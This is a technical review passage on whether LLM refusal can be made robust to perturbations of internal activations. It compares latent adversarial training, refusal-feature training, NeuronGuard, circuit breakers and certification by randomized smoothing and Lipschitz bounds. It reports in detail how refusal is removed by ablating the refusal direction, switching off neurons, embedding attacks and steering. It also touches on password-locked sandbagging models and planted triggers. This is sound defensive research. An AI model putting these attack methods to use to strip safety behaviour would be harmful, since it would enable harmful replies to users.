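Few studies report ε, and ε alone doesn't determine the relative size of a perturbation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, a 2026 study that used LAT for comparison, reports an ε of 6.0, applied at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. That is a relative size of 0.1 for an activation of length 60, and 1 for an activation of length 6. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer because each layer adds to the running sum, so the same ε allows a much larger relative change at the embedding than at layer 24.

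The search may also stop well short of ε. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* runs it for 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. Common optimisers change each number in the perturbation by roughly the learning rate per step, or less. A search that starts from zero could therefore change each number by about 0.016. In 4,096 dimensions, the perturbation's length would then be at most 0.016 × 64, or about 1. If the limit of 6.0 applied to each token, the search would never reach it, and the model would have trained against perturbations at most about a sixth as long as ε.

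If ε is fixed, training can also appear to succeed by making activations longer. Each layer of a model like Llama rescales its input to a standard length before using it. If training doubled the length of every activation and of everything later layers add, the model would behave almost exactly as before, but every perturbation of length ε would be half as large relative to the activation. The model would then pass a test at the same ε even though r(q), the smallest relative size that flips it, had not increased.

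Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of limits on that size in each experiment and selected one based on its results. These choices are reasonable for making a model more useful, but they make the results hard to compare with a theorem about distance.

### The first results did not test internal attacks

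Casper and colleagues used internal perturbations as a stand-in for failures that developers can't foresee, such as a hidden trigger planted in the training data. They weren't trying to protect models from people who can change activations. In Llama 2 7B, they measured how improbable harmful text became, not how often an attack succeeded. Latent adversarial training (LAT) gave better trade-offs than perturbing only the embeddings with one dataset, and about equal trade-offs with another. Some settings made the hidden triggers harder to remove.

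Sheshadri and colleagues measured attack success only for attacks through text. Those that write the first words of the model's reply succeeded on 48.8% of harmful requests to the original Llama 3 8B, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% after refusal training combined with embedding perturbations and targeted LAT. For an attack that searches for harmful strings of tokens, the rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. The combined method took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training and lowered the score on the general-knowledge exam from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

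These were strong results for 2024, although most of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. They don't show whether r(q) increased, because all of these attacks used text inputs.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a version of LAT that needs less compute. It trains a small add-on instead of all the weights and searches for perturbations on a pruned copy of the model. This version works best when the add-on covers a window of tokens at the end of the prompt and avoids very late layers. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) removes the need for a target reply, so it covers a broader range of bad behaviour. Its tests, like those from 2024, use jailbreak prompts.

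### Training without the refusal direction

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) calculates the perturbation instead of searching for it. Every four training steps, the method recalculates the refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It then removes this direction from the activations of some harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. This takes 50% more forward passes than ordinary training and no extra backward passes.

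They tested the trained models with an attack that sets each activation's component along the refusal direction to its average value for harmless requests. For typical harmful requests, this moves the activation by the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, so the attack is a fair test of robustness to small changes. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. Three automatic judges assessed the replies.

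| Extra training | Harmful replies, no attack | Harmful replies under the refusal-direction attack | General-knowledge exam | Harmless but risky-sounding requests answered | Forward passes, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 97.2% | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.9% | 50.8% | 65.0% | 96.4% | 1 |
| Training on text attacks | 4.8% | 43.9% | 64.4% | 90.2% | 2,566 |
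| Embedding perturbations | 7.4% | 36.5% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 11 |
| Targeted LAT | 3.3% | 45.0% | 63.8% | 98.0% | 11 |
| Refusal-feature training | 7.6% | 10.4% | 65.2% | 97.6% | 1.5 |

After refusal-feature training, the attack added only 2.8 percentage points to Llama's rate of harmful replies. It added more in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Training reduced the rate under attack from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma, but without an attack the trained models' rates were 5% to 6%. Some of the trained Llama's replies under attack began in a cheerful, compliant tone but still ended in a refusal.

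Targeted LAT, by contrast, hardly protected Llama from this attack. Yu and colleagues used the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, so its training data also differed. Still, the result shows that a model trained against a search for harmful perturbations can remain vulnerable to a simple perturbation that the search could in principle have found.

Refusal-feature training has a similar weakness, because the attack used to test it closely resembles the one used in training. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, because this direction ranked close to the most harmful in a comparison with 99 random vectors of the same length. This is weak evidence in 4,096 dimensions, where the closest of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 to the worst direction. If harm is proportional to this cosine,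 a direction with a cosine of 0.1 would do more harm than any of the 99, but only a tenth as much as the worst direction. In Joad and colleagues' results for Gemma, a better direction removed many more refusals, so the 10.4% figure for Llama may be a poor guide to other directions.

### Did latent adversarial training make refusal easier to remove?

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how LAT affects the refusal direction by comparing three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they subtracted one activation from the other, then calculated which directions accounted for most of the differences. They then ablated each model's own refusal direction at every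 layer and tested the model on 520 harmful requests.

| | Original | Embedding perturbations | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of differences along the main direction | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| Share along the next direction | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Requests refused after ablation | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated about 75% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two directions. Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread refusal across more directions, but they concluded that LAT had made the model more vulnerable to attacks that use its own refusal vector.

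The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The 95% confidence intervals for the LAT model (13.7% to 20.1%) and the original (16.9% to 23.9%) overlap, and the gap of 3.5 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment does show that LAT failed to protect the model from ablation, while embedding perturbations gave some protection.

The order of the three models fits Labunets's finding that refusal is harder to ablate when it is less concentrated. The stable rank of these differences is about 1.8 for LAT, 2.0 for the original and 2.3 for embedding perturbations. Yu and colleagues also found that embedding perturbations did better than LAT on Llama 3 8B, even though they used the targeted version of LAT at several layers.

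Abbas and colleagues also tested the refusal vectors of the original and LAT models on all three models. The LAT model's vector removed the most refusals in every case. LAT seems to have made the refusal direction easier to estimate accurately, which helps anyone who wants to remove it.

This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained with perturbations at a single early layer but attacked at every layer. LAT at more layers, or with a larger ε, might have a different effect.

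### Training on random noise

Gu and colleagues, whose random perturbations have the same norm as the activations, also trained models on such noise. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds a random vector at a layer where an earlier attack succeeded and trains the model for only 20 steps to give its original safe reply. They then average the new weights with the original ones, choosing the proportions so that the model's score on a common-sense test falls by no more than about five points.

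On attack cases kept out of training, the success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 60% to 28% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 36% to 13% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 35% to 30% in Llama 3.1 8B (all chat versions). Accuracy on school math problems fell by one to four points. The most vulnerable layer also moved, for example from layer 14 to 19 in Qwen, so protecting one layer can leave another as the easiest target.

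A large drop in the success rate of random noise can correspond to a tiny change in the distance to the boundary between refusal and compliance. Suppose Qwen's boundary were flat and equally far away for every request. By Ford and colleagues' formula, a success rate of 36% for noise of relative size 1 would put the boundary 0.6% of an activation's length away, and a rate of 13% would put it 1.9% away. The training would have tripled the distance, but an attacker who knew the right direction would still need a change of less than 2% of that length. These distances are only illustrative, because the real boundary may not be flat and Gu and colleagues renew the noise before each token.

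Casper and colleagues compared training networks on random perturbations with training them on harmful perturbations of the same length. In their image experiments, training on harmful perturbations produced all of the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Gu and colleagues had a stronger, gradient-based attack available but did not report how well the trained models withstood it.

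### Training with neurons switched off

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest success rates for an internal attack. Its method aims to spread refusal over many neurons. While a developer trains a model for some ordinary task, NeuronGuard fits a simple classifier at each layer to tell harmful from harmless requests. It zeroes the 5% of neurons that best indicate harm and trains the model to refuse without them. It refits the classifiers every 200 steps, because different neurons may now best indicate harm. An extra loss term keeps the model's predictions on harmful requests similar whether or not the selected neurons are zeroed.

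The main test was NeuroStrike, an attack that finds and switches off the neurons responsible for refusal. It succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 4% after NeuronGuard. The rate fell from 83% to 2% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 81% to 2% in Falcon3 7B. Training with embedding perturbations was much less effective, leaving the rate at 58% in Llama.

Gao and colleagues also designed two attacks with full knowledge of the defence. One found and removed refusal neurons five times in a row, and succeeded on 9% of requests. The other used a more flexible classifier to find neurons that a linear one might miss, and succeeded on 5%. Few other defences have been tested against attacks tailored to them. But on the undefended model these two attacks succeeded on 83% and 75% of requests, compared with 89% for NeuroStrike, so they may not be the strongest attacks available.

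NeuronGuard reduced some models' ability more than others'. After training on school math problems, accuracy was three points lower with NeuronGuard than without it in Llama, seven points lower in Qwen and two points lower in Falcon. Gao and colleagues did not report how often the defended models refuse harmless requests, which matters because the method trains so heavily on refusal.

It is also unclear whether spreading refusal out explains the whole benefit. NeuroStrike's success rate in Llama was 71% when training did not include missing neurons, and 78% when it did but lacked the term that keeps predictions similar. The two parts work only in combination, and Gao and colleagues did not measure how widely refusal had spread.

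All of these attacks switch neurons off. Someone who controls the activations can also add any vector to the residual stream, including one aimed at the point where the remaining neurons' signals come together. Gao and colleagues did not test this, so NeuronGuard's good results don't give a value for r(q). Their theorem doesn't give one either, because it concerns a model with the chosen neurons switched off, while the released model runs with all of them.

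### Circuit breakers

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the activations themselves instead of training the model to tolerate perturbations. It trains the model so that its activations stay the same as the original model's on harmless text but become unrelated to them on harmful text. If the model then starts to process or write something harmful, its activations should leave it unable to continue coherently.

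In the first tests, attacks on the embeddings succeeded on only 15.7% and 9.6% of requests to the two circuit-breaker models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that the attack had been very sensitive to its learning rate. After three simple changes, including a better optimiser, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests to both models.

The improved attack also succeeded on 100% of requests to three models without circuit breakers. It could use perturbations of any length, which is enough to make almost any usable model fail. So the result shows that the original search was poor, but not whether circuit breakers increase r(q). Attacks may still need a longer perturbation to succeed against a model with circuit breakers.

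*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) shows that changing an attack's settings can reverse the ranking of two defences. One configuration succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend, a related defence, and on 2% against circuit breakers. Another succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. The study's own defence, which also reshapes activations, did best, with none of six configurations succeeding on more than 2% of requests. But these attacks can only establish a lower limit on vulnerability, and circuit breakers had looked almost as strong before someone improved the attack.

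Circuit breakers seem to resist fixed edits to a model's internals. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested such an edit on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The edit recovered 99% of the hidden ability in ordinary locked models but none in models with circuit breakers. The paper's explanation is that the later layers disrupt the activations again on every run, whatever the edit did earlier. The paper also notes that attacks tailored to each input get past circuit breakers.

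The same study shows why an evaluation has to cover whole replies. In a circuit-breaker model that other researchers had released, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the ability when the test compared only the probabilities of the possible answers. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the actual recovery was 35%.

### Small changes to embeddings still work

An attack can make only a small change to an embedding even when the size of the change is not limited. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) compares several defences under attacks on the embeddings of harmful requests. Unrestricted attacks almost always succeeded, whatever the defence. The altered embeddings had nearly the same length as the originals and a cosine similarity to them very close to 1.

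For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the relative size of the change is √(2 − 2c). A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a relative change of 0.14, and a cosine of 0.999 to 0.045. These attacks were not designed to find the smallest change, so r(q) at the embedding could be even lower. These results are the most direct evidence so far that current defences leave r(q) small, at least when the attacker can change every token of the prompt.

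To tell the defences apart, the study had to limit the attack in another way. In one setting for Gemma 2 9B, the attacker could change only 112 of the 3,584 numbers in each token's embedding. The attack also ignored small gradients, which further reduced the attacker's control. The study describes these restrictions as limits on the number of bits an attacker controls, the quantity in Fort's scaling law. They are a sensible way to compare defences, but a defence that does well under them may still fail against a short perturbation that changes all the numbers in an embedding.

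Small changes to embeddings may also become larger as they move through the model, since each layer may amplify them. A change of relative size 0.1 at the embedding might become 0.5 by the middle of the model. If so, r(q) could be small at the embedding and large at layer 16.

### What would a convincing test look like?

Suppose two models have trained with perturbations of relative size up to 0.1, and one flips at 0.11 and the other at 0.5. Both get a perfect score in a test at 0.1, so only a test at larger sizes can show that the second is much more robust. Measuring the attack's success rate at a series of sizes would show this, as well as how r(q) varies between requests. The share of requests flipped at each size is the share with r(q) no larger than that size, provided that the search finds every perturbation that works.

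That condition is why the attacker has to know the defence. A vector that worked on the original model may point in the wrong direction after training has moved the boundary. In Abbas and colleagues' study, for example, a vector taken from the LAT model removed more of that model's refusals than a vector taken from the original model did. A proper test searches for a new perturbation on the defended model for each request, tries several starting points and optimiser settings, and counts only replies that are both coherent and harmful.

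Increasing the perturbation size also tests whether the search works. If an attack fails even when perturbations can be any length, the search is most likely broken. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* recommends using embedding attacks as this kind of sanity check and treating reports of high robustness to unlimited attacks with caution.

Perturbation sizes should be measured relative to the defended model's activations, not the original model's, because training may have made the activations longer. The attack should also cover layers that the training did not. If a model withstands perturbations at layer 16 but not at layer 20, an attacker with the weights will use layer 20.

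None of the defences above has passed a test that meets all these conditions. NeuronGuard was tested against attacks tailored to it, but not against added perturbations of a stated size. Refusal-feature training was tested against a change of a meaningful size, but only along one direction per layer. Proofs could replace the search, but only for the perturbation sizes and models they cover.

### Is the remaining weakness a limit of geometry or of training?

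If LAT worked as intended, r(q) would rise with ε, at least for a while. If there were a limit, larger values of ε would eventually stop increasing r(q), or would increase it only by making the model useless. None of the experiments above measured how r(q) changes with ε. Casper and colleagues varied ε, but looked at the trade-off between losses instead of the distance to a flip.

There is some indirect evidence that training with larger perturbations gives more protection. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analysed a simplified transformer that predicts numbers from examples in its prompt. They proved that an upper bound on its error under attack falls as the training perturbations at the embedding get larger. But the bound is for attacks through the prompt's tokens rather than on internal representations,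 and their model is linear, unlike real language models.

NeuronGuard offers an empirical version, with the share of neurons switched off in place of ε. When Gao and colleagues switched off 1% of neurons in training, NeuroStrike succeeded on 10% of requests to Llama. At 5% it succeeded on 4%, and at 20% or more it succeeded on none. But accuracy on the ordinary task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, fell from 93% to 88% at 20%, then more steeply to 84% at 25%.

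One limit on the perturbation size ε is the distance between the activations of harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one are a relative distance of 0.1 apart. If ε is larger than that, the search can move the harmful request's activations exactly onto the harmless one's. Step 3 then requires a refusal at the same point where step 4 requires a helpful answer, and no choice of weights in the later layers can satisfy both. The earlier layers would have to move the two requests' activations apart, or the model would start refusing harmless requests.

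This limit depends on how far apart a model places the two kinds of request, not on the number of dimensions as such. Training can change that distance, since LAT can also update the layers before the perturbation. It is an open question whether LAT can widen the gap enough for requests as similar as those about killing a process and killing a person.

A limit from concentration of measure would shrink as models get wider. For evenly spread activations, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem would put it at a relative size of about 0.05 at a width of 4,096, and half that at 16,384. If r(q) stopped rising near those sizes however developers trained their models, geometry would be the best explanation. If it stopped at the same relative size in narrow and wide models, the cause would more likely be the training or the closeness of the requests.

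So far, the failures look more like limits of training than effects of high-dimensional geometry. In Llama 3 8B, the same kind of attack succeeded on 53% or 10% of requests depending only on the extra training, with the model's width unchanged. The methods that failed had mostly trained on random noise, at a few layers, or with a search that missed simple directions. The strongest evidence for geometry as the cause is that embedding attacks in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* beat every defence with small changes. But those results also cover only existing defences. Nobody has yet trained a model with a thorough search at every layer and then measured how far its activations must move before it complies.

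## What size of perturbation can a model be proved to withstand?

NeuronGuard's low attack success rates show only that the attacks its developers tried rarely worked. A proof can show that no perturbation up to a stated size will succeed. Researchers call that size the certified radius. A usable model with a certified radius of 0.1 on most harmful requests would refute the claim that attacks of that size are unavoidable.

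A certificate guarantees only that a decision stays the same within the certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, that a confidently wrong model can also have a certificate, and will then stay wrong throughout that radius.

### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing gives any classifier a certified radius. It runs the classifier on many copies of an input, adds fresh bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if a noisy copy gets this answer with probability p, and p is above a half, no perturbation shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the vote. The proof takes four steps:

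1. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the input, and the classifier gives the winning answer on a share p of the cloud. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud by δ.
2. Of all classifiers that give this answer on a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at a right angle to δ.
3. For that classifier, the centre of the original cloud is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary.
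4. The winning answer keeps its majority until the centre crosses the boundary, so δ must be at least that long to change the vote. Every other classifier does at least as well.

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it covers networks of any size. If we know only p, we can't prove a larger radius, because the classifier with the flat boundary fails just beyond this one.

### What would a vote guarantee for Llama?

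We can apply this formula to Korznikov and colleagues' measurements. Suppose a developer runs Llama 3.1 8B many times on each request, adding a fresh random vector of relative size 0.75 to the middle-layer activations, and answers only if most of the runs comply. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, σ is about 0.0117 of the average activation length, as before. The model gives harmful replies 4.6% of the time, so p is 95.4%, and the certified radius σ·Φ⁻¹(0.954) is 0.0117 × 1.685, or about 0.020. A perturbation shorter than about 2% of the average activation length therefore could not change the vote.

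The isoperimetric inequality also gave 2%, as the distance within which half of the noisy activations can reach compliance. The two figures are the same because a flat boundary is the extreme case for both theorems. Of all compliance regions that contain 4.6% of the noise, the one behind a flat boundary grows most slowly when we add nearby points and gains the most when the noise moves towards it. So 2% is an upper limit on how far a typical noisy activation is from compliance, and a lower limit on how far the clean activation is from a changed vote. These limits are compatible because a single run can land in a small pocket of compliance that barely affects the vote.

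The guarantee applies to the voting system, not to a single run of Llama, so it gives no lower limit on r(q), the smallest relative size that flips the plain model. It also covers only attackers who add the same vector to every token, as Korznikov and colleagues did. To cover a different change at each token, the developer would need to add independent noise at each token, and the radius would limit the combined length of all the changes. If that radius were also 0.02, a change spread evenly over 100 tokens would be covered only up to 0.02/√100 = 0.002 per token.

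At this width, the certified radius is the relative size of the noise times Φ⁻¹(p)/64:

| Relative size of the noise | 95.4% of runs don't comply | 99.9% don't comply | None of 100,000 runs comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| 2.0 | 5.3% | 9.7% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 48% | 60% |

The last column gives the largest radius that 100,000 runs can establish with 99.9% confidence, because even unanimous runs don't prove that p is exactly 1. The radius grows only slowly as the failure rate falls, but it grows in direct proportion to the noise the model tolerates. However, more noise usually means more failures. On the one request that Korznikov and colleagues tested at strength 2.0, Llama complied 18% of the time, which would give a radius of only 2.9%.

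Training a model on noise can increase the size of perturbation it can be proved to withstand. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used Llama 3 8B to classify network traffic and added noise to the traffic data. Training on noisy data raised the share of answers that were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.05 from 20.6% to 76%, although the same method failed on another dataset. Training on random activation noise, as Gu and colleagues did, could help in the same way, because lowering a voting system's failure rate under noise increases the guaranteed distance.

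Certificates may also cover larger perturbations if they use the shape of the data, which smoothing ignores. Pal and colleagues built a classifier for handwritten digits that assumes each digit's images lie near a low-dimensional flat subspace. They could certify its predictions against some perturbations that were too large for smoothing to certify.

### The costs of smoothing

The 4.6% rate is an average over 100 requests, but each prompt needs its own estimate of p. For a request where 40% of noisy runs comply, the radius would be only 0.3%. If more than half of the runs comply, the system answers the harmful request without any attack.

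The estimates also take many runs. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds for a photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection. A language model would have to write at least the start of a reply in each run. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual sample sizes as impractical for large models and studies how the radius shrinks with fewer samples. Voting without calculating a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per image, but gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

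Noise also damages the answers. As Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1.0, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% to 44%, even though they had trained each network on noise of the same strength. A language model could avoid some of this damage by using the noisy runs only for the vote and writing its answer in a clean run. But the model must still comply with harmless requests during the noisy runs. Noise ten times as long as the activations would probably turn every reply into nonsense, which counts as non-compliance, so the system would have a large certified radius but refuse every request.

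*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes a practical defence of this kind, which adds noise to the embeddings of the user's text and combines several runs. One version adds noise only at right angles to each embedding. Cohen and colleagues' formula requires equal noise in every direction, so it doesn't cover that version.

Other certificates count changed tokens instead of measuring the perturbation's length. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), a GPT-4o-based detector of harmful prompts had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. Replacing a token can change its embedding by more than the embedding's own length, but this certificate covers only changes from one real token to another, so it gives no guarantee against even a tiny change to an embedding if the result matches no token.

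### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a model's top choice for the next token scores 5 points higher than the runner-up. To change that choice, a perturbation must close the gap, so its length must be at least 5/(√2·L), which is 0.35 for L = 10. The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. Computing this guarantee takes only one run of the model and no added noise. But it covers only one token, so a whole refusal is guaranteed to withstand only perturbations smaller than the lowest bound among its tokens.

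The usual way to bound L for a deep network is to multiply its layers' constants, but the product can be far larger than L. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave both numbers unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that the residual stream has a similar problem. If a layer's contribution can change as fast as its input, adding it to the running sum can double the bound. Llama 3.1 8B makes 64 such additions, two in each of its 32 layers, so the bound could reach 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, even if no contribution amplified its input.

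Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies one token's vector by another's, so its output can change faster as the vectors get larger. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

Newhouse and colleagues therefore changed the transformer's design. They replaced the running sum with a weighted average, scaled attention down, removed the steps that normalise activations, and limited the size of the weights throughout training. With L below 10, their 145-million-parameter model predicted the next token of web text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for a standard model. When they relaxed the limits enough to match the standard model's accuracy, the bound on L rose to 10^264, which makes the certified radius practically zero.

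Such a bound is a poor measure of how fragile the model is. The largest number in any of its activations on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that it operates far from the worst case. They also compared two small image networks with the same accuracy, and the one with the lower bound withstood attacks better. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) proposes a transformer whose output provably changes no faster than the token it is processing, whatever the other tokens are. The output may change faster than those other tokens do, but the rate is still bounded. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

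### Proofs about small models

Verification methods bound a particular model's output near a particular input, so their bounds can be much tighter than a single constant for all inputs. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. It proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the current token can also change. No known method solves NP-hard problems efficiently in general.

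Faster methods find the worst case for each operation separately and add the results. Suppose one operation adds δ² to an output and a later one subtracts δ², for any δ between −1 and 1. The two cancel, but adding their separate worst cases gives a possible increase of 1. Ataei's method considers the operations together, and its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. On every attention head in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, it gave tighter bounds than the standard methods, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei tested perturbations with relative sizes from 0.001 to 0.05. Each bound covers only one head, so we can't infer from it what the other heads and layers will do.

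Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, allowed every number in every token's embedding to change by up to a fixed amount. They tried to prove that heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small would keep attending most to the same token in 60 prompts with a repeated name. With changes of up to 0.0005, they could prove this for one head on all 60 prompts and for another on only one prompt. At 0.002, they could prove it for neither head. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

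The method also extends to later layers and whole models, but there it estimates one error term by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, so the results are not strict proofs. It took about 45 minutes per input on GPT-2 medium, and Llama 3.1 8B has more than 20 times as many parameters.

*Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much a perturbation of the embeddings can shift the next-token probabilities without triggering a monitor of the model's attention. Nguyen and Zhu applied their measure to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo 125M. Neither model had safety training, so the results don't show how large a change would undo a refusal.

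### A detector with an exact radius

The certified radius of a linear detector is simple to calculate. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a defence against attackers who hide instructions in a web page or email that the model will read (prompt injection). At each of several layers, AEGIS measures how far the activation extends along a unit vector w that separates instructions from ordinary information. It flags the text if this score reaches a threshold b.

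A perturbation of a given length changes the score most when it points along w, and the change then equals that length. If a harmless text has score s, no perturbation shorter than b − s can make the detector flag it, so b − s is the guaranteed radius. When the detector combines several layers and k of them must flag the text, the guaranteed radius is the kth smallest of the layers' radii. For example, if the radii are 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and three layers must flag the text, the guaranteed radius is 2.

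This guarantee protects against false alarms. For security, the more important case is an attack that the detector has caught, and the same reasoning gives a radius of s − b for one layer. Guaranteeing the whole vote is harder because an attacker may change only an early layer, and later layers may amplify that change. The radii limit the change at each layer where a detector reads the activations, so the guarantee also requires a limit on the amplification, which brings back the problem with Lipschitz bounds.

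The radius guarantees only the alarm, not the model's answer. In 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 perpendicular directions in which a perturbation of any size leaves a single layer's score unchanged, and some of them may change the model's reply. If the system blocks everything the detector flags, a guaranteed alarm also guarantees that the user gets no answer. But this doesn't protect against texts that the detector misses, or against an attacker who changes activations after the last layer the detector reads. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also remove the detector, just as they can remove a vote.

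The exact radius can still be small, since a detector can separate two classes well even when they lie close together. Smoothing would not increase it, because Cohen and colleagues showed that smoothing a linear classifier gives exactly the same radius.

### How far apart are guarantees and attacks?

These sizes come from different models, layers and sets of tokens, so the comparison is only rough:

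| Perturbation | Relative size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One vector added to all tokens, Llama 3.1 8B with a vote | 0.02 | Guaranteed, in the illustration above |
| The same, if none of 100,000 noisy runs complied | 0.045 | Guaranteed, but hypothetical |
| All embeddings of a prompt, existing defences | 0.14 or less, if the cosine is at least 0.99 | Attacks almost always succeed |
| One token's activation, Qwen3 1.7B | About 0.3 | Chosen directions undo most refusals to guess |
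| A random vector added to all tokens, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 4.6% of replies are harmful |

The size of a successful attack is an upper limit on what that model can withstand, and a guarantee is a lower limit that a better proof might raise. For Llama with a vote, nobody knows what happens between 0.02 and much larger perturbations.

If activations were evenly spread and refusal took up at most half of the space, then by Shafahi and colleagues' theorem almost every refused request would be within 0.05 of a different decision at this width. If a model still answered harmless requests but had a certified radius above 0.05 on most harmful ones, that would prove that at least one of those conditions is false. By the formula above, a vote could reach that radius if the model tolerated noise of relative size 2.0 with the same 4.6% failure rate.

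A wider model would need to tolerate more noise to keep the same relative certified radius. If the relative size of the noise and the failure rate stay the same, this radius halves each time the width quadruples, just as in the concentration theorems. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate stronger noise, because it takes more noise per pixel to hide what they show. For example, if an image has four copies of each pixel, averaging them halves the noise, so σ can double. The image vector's norm also doubles, so the relative certified radius stays the same. A wider language model could benefit in the same way if it used its extra dimensions to store several copies of the same information about harmful requests.

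## Do the limits in activation space matter to someone who can only send text?

A certificate covers every perturbation up to its radius, but no text could cause the great majority of them. Prompts can move a model's activations only to points that some sequence of tokens produces. So r(q), the smallest relative size of a perturbation that flips the model on a request q, could be tiny even for a model that resists every prompt.

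### Which activations can text reach?

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. In 4,096 dimensions, the points on a sphere within 50 degrees of a given activation make up about one part in 10^476 of it. So less than a millionth of the sphere lies within 50 degrees of the final activation of any of these prompts.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered activation almost never matches one that text produces. A match would require the model's weights to satisfy an analytic equation. Such an equation holds either for all weights or only for a set with zero probability, and they construct weights for which it fails. The result covers random steering vectors and those computed as differences between average activations. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token almost surely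 fails to match that prompt's activation at the next token.

This result concerns only exact matches. Mishra and colleagues build on an earlier proof that different prompts almost never produce the same activation. But models give the same reply to many different prompts, because the reply depends on which region an activation falls in. A prompt can therefore have the same effect as a steering vector without reproducing the steered activations. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close text can come to a steered activation for future work.

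Their experiments used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They tried to reconstruct prompts from activations by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This worked for ordinary activations, but for steered activations it found no match even at the first position. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original request back, and the model behaved as it does without steering.

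They also tried prompts containing up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With more examples, Llama 3.2 1B complied more often, but its activations moved farther from the steered ones, so the prompts caused compliance in a different way than steering did.

A model can also resist a text attack without resisting steering. In the original Llama 3 8B, a simple attack that dictates how the reply begins succeeded on 93% of harmful requests, and steering succeeded on 99%. In a version with latent adversarial training (LAT), the text attack never succeeded, but steering still succeeded on 91%. Mishra and colleagues scored replies by searching for set phrases, so some of the replies counted in that 91% may be nonsense.

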